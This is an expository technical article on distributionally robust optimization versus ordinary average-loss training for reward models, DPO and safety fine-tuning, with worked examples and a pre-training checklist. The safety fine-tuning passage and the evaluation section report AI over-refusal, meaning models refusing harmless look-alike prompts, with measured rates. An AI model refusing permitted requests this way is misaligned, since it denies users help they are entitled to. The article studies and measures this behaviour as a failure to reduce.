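# Distributionally robust training versus empirical risk minimization for alignment objectives

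## Average-case and worst-case training, and what it means for one to beat the other

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers serve its users and it declines requests for help with serious harm. They gather examples of good and bad answers, choose a loss (a number that is large when the model does badly on an example), and change the model's parameters to reduce it. They usually minimize the average loss over their examples, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM). Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. The argument for DRO is that users and their questions differ from those in the training data, so a model with a low average loss can still serve some users badly. However, protecting against unlikely distributions can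 make answers worse for everyone else.

### The losses of alignment training

The usual raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ and two answers, of which an annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$. Most developers turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between the scores:

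$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward model is a network that computes the score. Developers fit it by minimizing the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, over the pairs. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the loss equals $\log 2$, about 0.693, when both answers score the same, which is equivalent to guessing at random, and that it approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

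A reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more into one number, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out. The labels are judgments that people make under time pressure and from their own cultural context, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that "two reasonable annotators may disagree."

The score is also only a means to an end, the policy. This is the language model itself, regarded as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy to maximize

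$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

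Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the closed form of the best policy, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and solved it for the reward. The reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the policy:

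$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

If training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are initially zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. The gradient then gives more weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly, so ordinary DPO already leans toward hard examples, even without added robustness. For example, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for writing, instruction following and safety, with more than 100,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$.

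Safety fine-tuning applies similar losses to requests that a model should decline. In a simple version, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with ordinary answers, and minimize the negative log-probability of the target answer, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With DPO, the refusal serves as the preferred answer. Developers include harmless prompts because a harmless request can be worded like a harmful one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast a question about how to shoot someone with a question about where to shoot a good photo. Refusing harmless requests like the second is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to training data in which harmful prompts also contain innocent phrases, so the model learns to associate refusal with both the harmful and the innocent content. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing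 Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe a trade-off in which safety on harmful prompts improves while refusals of harmless ones increase.

### The two objectives

Each of the reward-model, DPO and safety losses is a number $\ell(\theta; z)$ for model parameters $\theta$ and one training example $z$. With $n$ examples, the two objectives are

$$\text{ERM:}\;\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

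*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) points out that standard DPO is ERM in this sense, so it assumes that preferences in use follow the same distribution as preferences in training. In the DRO objective, $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions the developer wants protection against. The inner maximum picks the distribution in the set that gives the current model the highest loss, and the outer minimum picks the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. For the policy objective, where larger values are better, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) swaps the minimum and maximum, so the policy maximizes its lowest KL-regularized reward across the prompt distributions in the set.

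The idea predates its use in machine learning by decades. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming, which supplies the theory behind ERM, assumes that a single distribution is exactly right. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and treats every outcome in a set alike, which can make its decisions too conservative for practical use. DRO uses probabilities but treats their exact values as uncertain.

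Three kinds of ambiguity set recur in alignment work. Group DRO uses the set of all mixtures of some named groups of examples. The worst mixture can always put all its weight on one group, so group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group. Divergence-based DRO reweights the observed examples within a limit measured by total variation, chi-squared or KL divergence. Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary move examples a limited distance instead of only reweighting them. The difference between the last two matters when users submit inputs that aren't in the dataset, because, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains, a KL set around a dataset contains no distribution that gives weight to an unobserved example.

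The radius determines the size of a divergence or Wasserstein set. At radius zero, the set contains only the training distribution, so DRO is the same as ERM. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large radii can produce "overly pessimistic models" fitted to implausible distributions. Dong (2026) stresses in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the kind of set also determines which shifts the training protects against.

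### One model for two groups

Suppose a model must estimate how likely a user is to prefer the shorter of two answers. Group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and prefers the shorter answer with probability 0.8. Group B supplies the other 10% and prefers it with probability 0.3. The model cannot tell which group a user belongs to, so it must output the same probability, $p$, for every user. For a group whose true probability is $q$, the expected logistic loss is $-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$.

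ERM learns to predict the overall frequency, $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. The loss is then about 0.51 for group A and 1.06 for group B, with an average of 0.56. Group B's loss is well above 0.693, the loss from predicting 0.5 for every example.

Group DRO lowers $p$ because B has the larger loss, and that loss falls as $p$ falls. A's loss rises until the two are equal at $p = 0.5$, where both are 0.69. Lowering $p$ further would make A the worst group. At $p = 0.5$, B's loss is much lower than it was, but the model has no preference. ERM would give the same answer on a hypothetical population in which B supplied 60% of the comparisons.

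| Model | Output $p$ | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss, 10% B | Average loss, 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Model told the group | 0.80 for A, 0.30 for B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

A model that receives the group as an input does better than both on every column. No change of objective can match it, because the other two models lack that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context: anything that affects the annotator's choice but is absent from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from customers who are mostly well off. Most of them don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the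 assistant mentions it less, which helps the majority a little and hurts the students who need it a lot.

They also prove that, with hidden context and answers compared uniformly at random, ordinary preference learning ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes the fit as reconciling conflicting judgments into one score per response. ERM thus already weights people in proportion to the comparisons they supply, so it is not a neutral default that DRO disturbs.

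### Four standards of "better"

In the example, ERM has the lower average loss over the training distribution (0.56 versus 0.69), while group DRO has the lower loss on the worst group (0.69 versus 1.06). Both measurements can be correct, so a verdict on DRO has to be relative to a stated standard, as the later verdicts are. Performance under a specified shift and the quality of the final trained policy are two other standards that matter in practice.

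Improving worst-group performance can require a much smaller loss in average performance than it does here. Sagawa's team trained classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. With early stopping, group DRO had an average test accuracy of 91.8%, against 94.6% for ERM, and a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, against 25.0%. ERM trained to convergence reached 41.1% on its worst group, so the comparison with early-stopped ERM somewhat overstates DRO's advantage, but the gap is still very large.

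Average accuracy fell only slightly because the photograph shows the hair. A single classifier can be right about every group, and the robust objective only has to give the rare group more weight. In the two-group example, nothing in the input distinguishes A from B, so the objective can only compromise between them. Preference data can contain both kinds of conflict, which is a reason to test whether results from image classification hold there.

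A specified shift is a stated change between training and use. Jian and Yang distinguish changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts, and in what people prefer. If the mix of groups changes so that B's share of users grows, ERM has the lower loss until B makes up about 34% of users. At one half, group DRO has the lower loss, 0.69 against 0.78. Which of the two models does better therefore depends on the shift the evaluator specifies. Predicting $p = 0.5$ gives a loss of 0.69 under any preferences, including ones nobody thought to specify. This protects completely against changes in preferences, but a model that does it never predicts which response people will prefer. Dong lists reduced average utility among the limitations of robust DPO for related reasons.

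Experimenters choose the shift when they choose the test data. Mandal and colleagues study a change of prompts, so they train on one collection of preferences and test on two others. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) study a change of tastes, so they take training preferences from one reward model and evaluate the result on different reward objectives. A win in either experiment is little evidence of how a method would perform under other shifts.

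All three of these measures can fail to track the quality of the final policy. Suppose the policy is trained on the KL-regularized objective with $\beta = 0.1$. At $p = 0.75$, the short answer scores $\log 3$ higher than the long one, and the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a short answer by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. For most reference models, the resulting policy will almost always give the short answer, which suits group A 80% of the time and group B 30%. At $p = 0.5$, the scores are equal and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds.

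If the reference model gave short answers half the time, each group receives its preferred answer half the time under group DRO, and the worst group does better than under ERM. If the reference model gave short answers only a tenth of the time, group B receives its preferred answer 66% of the time and group A 26%. The worst group is now A, and its 26% is below the worst group's 30% under ERM, even though group DRO had the better worst-group loss.

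This dependence on the starting model also appears in real training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured whether more accurate reward models produced better policies, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even for accuracy measures they had designed to predict policy quality better. Their theory partly explains this result. Some errors help because a reward model that underrates a mediocre but likely answer can stop the policy from settling on it.

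*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark predicts results well for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The link to RLHF results is weaker because they also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model lineage. If DRO makes a reward model more accurate, that is therefore decent evidence of better best-of-N answers but much weaker evidence of a better RLHF policy.

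DPO trains the policy directly, but its loss can also be misleading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a DPO run that reached a reward margin of 1.0 and a training accuracy of about 1.0 while the model's freely generated answers did not change. This is only one model, trained on a small preference dataset, but it shows that high training accuracy does not prove that behavior has changed.

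Evaluating a safety-tuned policy takes at least two measurements. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measures the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely and the share of harmless look-alikes that it refuses. On translated versions of the HarmBench test prompts, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both answered 0.4% unsafely, so a comparison on harmful prompts alone would have scored them as equal. But Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. Expert raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, so the true rates of over-refusal may be lower.

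## Checking whether the robust objective can change the trained model

All four standards of comparison assume that DRO and ERM produce different models, but sometimes the models are the same or differ only in the strength of the same learned preferences. The theory behind these cases depends on assumptions that developers can check, mostly with an ordinary ERM run.

### Worst-case accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. A robust version would take the lowest accuracy over all distributions close to the test data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when closeness is measured by a divergence, the robust version ranks models in the same order as ordinary accuracy.

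Total variation is the easiest case to work out. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of the comparisons wrong. All errors cost the same, so the adversary can do no better than to take probability from comparisons that the model gets right and give it to comparisons that it gets wrong. With a radius of $\rho$, it can move $\rho$ in total, so

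$$\text{worst-case error} = \min(1,\; e + \rho) \qquad \text{for } e > 0.$$

A model without errors has a worst-case error of zero, because reweighting cannot add comparisons that are absent from the data. At a radius of 0.10, two reward models with error rates of 0.20 and 0.25 have worst-case error rates of 0.30 and 0.35, so the gap between them stays at 0.05. CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ instead divides the error by $\alpha$, and a chi-squared set adds a multiple of $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. In both cases, the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 1, after which it no longer distinguishes between models. A developer who chooses the learning rate by worst-case accuracy will therefore make the same choice as one who uses ordinary accuracy.

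Training uses the logistic loss, which distinguishes small errors from large ones, so DRO can change the trained model here. Hu and colleagues showed that a stationary point (parameters at which the gradient is zero) of divergence-based DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Their theorem covers models that output a single number, such as the score gap $m = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ between two answers.

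For a KL set, the steeper loss has a simple form. The adversary weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ falls as the radius grows. For a given $\gamma$, DRO then minimizes the average of $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, which for a comparison won by $y_1$ equals $(1+e^{-m})^{1/\gamma}$. If the model is flexible enough to fit every comparison separately and has unlimited data, setting the derivative to zero gives

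$$m_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the probability that people prefer $y_1$. ERM gives the same expression without the fraction in front. DRO thus shrinks every score gap by the same factor and reverses none of them, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answers as before.

In RLHF, this shrinkage has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty $\beta$ by $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$. In the earlier example, people choose the short answer 75% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ halves the score gap, so the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a short answer by $3^5 = 243$ instead of about 59,000. ERM with $\beta = 0.2$ gives exactly the same policy.

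Real reward models have limited data and capacity, so DRO can also change how they rank answers, though not necessarily for the better. The steeper loss gives extreme errors more influence, including comparisons with wrong labels. Suppose a model is confidently right about a mislabeled comparison, so that its score gap $m$ in the direction of the label is $-5$. The slope of the logistic loss then has a magnitude just under 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the steeper loss is $e^{-m}$ plus a constant, and the magnitude of its slope is about 148.

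The ranking theorem depends on the adversary being able to weight each example separately. If the adversary can only weight whole groups, the ranking can change. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and group B supplies 10%. One reward model errs on 15% of A's comparisons and 65% of B's, or 20% overall, and another errs on 22% of both. The first model has a slightly lower worst-case error under total variation with a radius of 0.10 (30% versus 32%), but the second has a much lower one under group DRO (22% versus 65%).

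Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversary on eight classification datasets with linear models. KL-based DRO over single examples had a higher average error than ERM in all 12 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. Their theorem implies that it was therefore no better on the worst-case error it was meant to reduce. When the adversary could reweight only named groups, DRO lowered the worst-case error over group mixtures in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In a letter-recognition task, that error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The test used the same groups as training, so the experiment provides little evidence about shifts that the developer has not named.

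### Models that fit all of their training data

Even with named groups, DRO can only affect training through differences in loss. If a model has zero loss on every training example, it has zero loss under every reweighting of them, so it is optimal for both ERM and DRO. Large networks can often get very close to zero training loss.

Many models can fit the same data perfectly, so DRO might steer training toward a better one. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies every method that minimizes a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training. This class includes group DRO, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, as well as importance weighting, which uses fixed weights to make the training data resemble a target population. It excludes Wasserstein DRO, because that method changes the examples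 themselves.

Zhai and colleagues' argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector. Reweighting the examples changes the multiples, but the total change in the parameters is still a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label, so every weighting that brings the loss to zero from the same starting point ends at the same parameters. They confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same model.

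The result also holds for very wide networks with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models during training. Weak regularization does not change the conclusion. If a penalty on the size of the parameters still lets the training loss fall below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the digit experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but different ones with a coefficient of 10, which also kept the training loss above zero.

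The logistic loss needs a different argument because no finite parameters bring it to zero. The parameters keep growing, and only their direction converges. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the classifier that separates the examples by the widest margin, regardless of the example weights, as long as none of them goes to zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) showed that the weights can still affect the speed of convergence when a linear model can separate the data. The proof does not extend to wide networks without regularization, because the growing parameters break the linear approximation. A similar result holds when training penalizes large parameters. If the penalty is too weak to keep the training loss well above zero, a very wide network ends up agreeing with a widest-margin classifier that does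 not depend on the example weights, except on inputs close to that classifier's boundary. These theorems do not cover networks of realistic width, the case closest to alignment training, so that case needs experiments.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise,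 but it still suggests that very large changes in the weights had little effect.

They saw the same fading when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, so it is not limited to images. An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached consistent conclusions.

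Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO itself in the same regime. They used CelebA's photographs of celebrities, Waterbirds, in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and MultiNLI, in which BERT must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds it is the background, since most waterbirds appear over water and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one over land. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

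| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard regularization | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | no gain |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | no gain |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
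| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO gained almost nothing until something stopped the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because early stopping and the L2 penalty also hurt ERM's worst group on the two image datasets. Group DRO still leads by about 28, 41 and 11 points in those rows.

Waterbirds is an exception, because Group DRO gained 17 points there under standard regularization even though both models classified every training image correctly. Perfect training accuracy therefore suggests that DRO may do nothing, but doesn't prove it. Regularization also has to suit the model. For BERT, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty did not.

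Regularization leaves a larger gap between training and test performance for some groups than for others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that the adversary gives small groups extra weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. These large gains come from datasets with known shortcuts and accurate group labels. Zhai and colleagues cite two broad benchmark studies in which methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even with early stopping.

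### Whether preference training fits its data

Preference training can differ from these experiments in ways that favor DRO. Developers often make only one or a few passes over the comparisons, and the labels can contradict one another. Neither guarantees that any loss remains for DRO to reduce.

In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each comparison before training on it. If people split 75 to 25 and the input does not reveal who is asking, the average loss on these unseen comparisons cannot fall below 0.56, so DRO always has some loss to act on. With repeated passes, a large model can memorize the individual choices unless the same comparison appears with both labels, and many datasets contain each comparison only once. Byrd and Lipton included a test with 5% of the labels flipped, and they note that a network could still separate the finite training set even though the underlying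 classes overlapped.

You can check this by measuring the trained model's loss for each group over the whole training set and comparing it with the loss on held-out comparisons. A training loss far below the held-out loss suggests memorization. Training accuracy is a poor substitute for training loss. For example, Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 ordered nearly all of its training pairs correctly, but a pair at its reward margin of 1.0 still has a loss of 0.31, so DRO has plenty of loss left to reweight.

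A short run can also end before DRO has had time to take effect. When DPO starts from the reference model, all pairs initially have the same loss, so a divergence-based adversary cannot raise the loss by reweighting them. Group DRO adjusts its weights gradually. In the version Zhai and colleagues describe, each step multiplies the weight of group $g$ by $e^{\nu L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\nu$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

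Suppose two groups have losses of 0.51 and 1.06, as under ERM in the earlier example, and $\nu = 0.01$. If the losses stayed constant, 100 steps would change the ratio of the weights by a factor of about 1.7, and 1,000 steps by a factor of about 245. If the weights start out equal, the 100-step run is close to plain training on equal amounts of data from each group, and any gain may come from that balance. Developers can check for this by recording the weights during training.

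Even when the weights change, they may have little effect on the model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later theoretical work suggesting that, after a finite number of steps, the weights affect the bound on test error through the margins and through how well they balance the training and target distributions. Researchers can test the effect directly by adapting Byrd and Lipton's comparison of random seeds. If a DRO model and an ERM model disagree about held-out comparisons no more often than two ERM models trained with different seeds, the objective has not measurably changed the model.

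### What DRO can gain without a shift

Part of the case for DRO applies even without a distribution shift. A training set is a random sample, so its distribution differs slightly from the one it was drawn from, and a small ambiguity set might protect against that difference. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, showed that in large samples this protection does not lower the true loss.

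The idea is visible with a single parameter. Sampling noise moves the ERM estimate away from the best value by a random amount $Z/\sqrt{n}$, where $Z$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. DRO adds a systematic displacement $b$, which grows with the radius. Near the optimum the loss is approximately quadratic with some curvature $h$, so the expected excess over the lowest achievable loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{h}{2}\Big(\tfrac{Z}{\sqrt n} + b\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2\Big).$$

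Any displacement raises the excess loss. If $b$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, DRO and ERM perform the same to leading order, and if it shrinks more slowly, DRO is worse. When the two shrink at the same rate, Lam proves that DRO's excess loss is higher on average and more variable, so even a risk-averse evaluator should prefer ERM. The theorem covers divergence-based sets, and Wasserstein sets when the loss is convex in the data.

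A well-chosen penalty can still reduce the expected excess by an amount of order $1/n^2$, but this is negligible compared with the leading term of order $1/n$. The result also assumes a smooth loss, a radius that shrinks to zero, and a fixed number of parameters as the sample grows. A reward model with a few thousand trainable parameters and 100,000 comparisons comes reasonably close to these conditions, but a fully fine-tuned language model with billions of parameters does not, so the theorem does not rule out a gain there.

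Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, found such gains in smaller or harder samples. They study chi-squared sets whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $\rho$ is the radius and the divergence is half the average squared change in the weights, the worst-case loss is

$$\text{average loss} + \sqrt{2\rho \times \text{variance of the loss}},$$

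provided that the losses vary enough. The adversary reaches this value by raising each example's weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. DRO therefore prefers a model with steady losses to one that has a slightly lower average and occasional large errors. This can help because an average over steady losses is a more reliable estimate of performance on new data. In one case that they call somewhat contrived, DRO's excess loss falls at the rate $\log n / n$, while ERM's falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

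Another of their examples resembles a vote between two answers. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first answer, and a developer codes a vote for it as $+1$ and a vote for the second as $-1$, then fits a number $\theta$ by minimizing the average distance $|\theta - \text{vote}|$. The best choice is $\theta = 1$, with an expected loss of 0.9. The neutral choice, $\theta = 0$, gives a loss of 1.0, and $\theta = -1$ gives 1.1.

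With 100 votes, ERM follows the majority and picks the wrong side about 13% of the time. DRO with a radius of 0.02 picks a side only if at least 60 votes agree. This reduces the worst outcome, picking the wrong side, to about 0.2% of the time, but DRO picks neither side about 82% of the time. Its average excess loss is about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for ERM, even though the loss is not smooth and Lam's theorem does not apply.

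Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their estimator loses some efficiency in classical large-sample problems, which agrees with Lam. In their experiments, it improved performance on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones. Without a distribution shift, then, DRO is most promising when data are scarce and losses vary widely. A developer who wants a lower average loss should require evidence from held-out data that DRO achieves it.

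### When ERM on other data would give the same model

If a real shift justifies DRO, the developer might still reach the same model by changing the data. Sagawa and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle when the loss is convex and the ambiguity set and the allowed parameters are convex and bounded. The ambiguity set then contains some distribution $Q^*$ for which the DRO solution also minimizes the ordinary expected loss. In the two-group example, $Q^*$ is the population with 60% of its comparisons from group B. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), by Słowik and Bottou, is about this relation between DRO and data curation.

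The convex case includes reward models in which developers train only a final linear layer and DPO for policies whose answer scores are linear in the parameters, but not full fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-example non-convex problem in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The DRO solution lies between the low points of the two loss curves. Minimizing a weighted average always moves the model to one of those low points, where the other example has a high loss.

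Even in the convex case, the right weights depend on the DRO solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Developers can instead guess the weights, most simply by using balanced sampling to weight every group equally. With the best settings for each method, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, achieving more than four-fifths of group DRO's gain over ERM. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, because the model fitted the rare groups at the expense of the others. Balanced sampling can therefore compete with DRO on some datasets, but it can't always replace it.

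Neither DRO nor reweighting the data can supply information that the input lacks. If the input does not reveal which group a user belongs to, as in the two-group example, the developer needs a more informative input, such as one that includes the user's stated preference for length.

### A checklist before training

1. Is there residual loss? Measure the ERM model's final training loss in each group. If it is close to zero everywhere, group or divergence-based DRO will probably need early stopping or stronger regularization to make a difference.

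2. Do the groups conflict? Fine-tune the ERM model briefly on its worst group and see whether the other groups get worse on held-out data. If they do not, more data or more weight for the worst group may be enough. If they do, check whether the input contains what the model needs to tell the groups apart.

3. Is capacity limited? Train more parameters, or train for longer, and see whether the worst group improves on held-out data as well as in training. If it does, a larger ERM run may remove the trade-off that DRO would manage. If only the training loss improves, the model is memorizing.

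4. Is a real shift expected? Write down which groups, prompts or preferences are likely to change and by how much. If none are, and the sample is large relative to the number of trainable parameters, ERM is the better default.

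## Choosing the family of distributions and its size

A developer who expects a shift needs an ambiguity set that contains that shift and as little else as possible. The kind of set encodes an assumption about how use will differ from training, and the radius limits how large the difference can be.

### Reweighting the training examples

Total variation, CVaR, chi-squared and KL sets keep the $n$ training examples and change only their weights. ERM gives every example a weight of $1/n$, so its objective for a batch of four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 is their mean, 0.8. The adversary replaces these weights with nonnegative weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to one and make the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ as large as the set allows.

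A total variation set requires $\frac12 \sum_i |q_i - \frac1n| \le \rho$. It suits a developer who thinks that a share $\rho$ of ordinary requests may give way to the hardest ones in the data. The adversary takes weight from the lowest losses and gives all of it to the highest. With $\rho = 0.25$, the weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss rises to 1.25. Kuhn and colleagues describe the general form, which combines a CVaR with the largest loss:

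$$\rho \max_i \ell_i + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell).$$

In the batch, this is $0.25 \times 2.0 + 0.75 \times 1.0$. Nothing limits the weight on a single example, so with a radius of 0.1, a tenth of the total weight can fall on one comparison out of 100,000, which happens in few real distribution shifts.

CVaR caps each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. The corresponding claim is that any subpopulation making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data could become the whole user base. For the worst half of the batch, the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the loss is 1.3. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the equivalent form

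$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that a developer can train along with the model. Examples with losses below it do not affect the update. The cap also means that no group can grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a group with 1% of the data can reach only 2%.

A chi-squared set limits the typical change in the weights instead of the largest one, through $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the weights rise in a straight line with the loss, to 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55, and the batch loss is 1.30. The mean-plus-variance formula for small radii gives the same number. A form that also holds when the adversary drops some examples entirely is

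$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\, \Big( \frac1n \sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)^2 \Big)^{1/2} \Big\}.$$

Levy and colleagues include a factor of one half in the divergence and Kuhn and colleagues leave it out, so a radius of 0.25 in the first convention equals 0.5 in the second.

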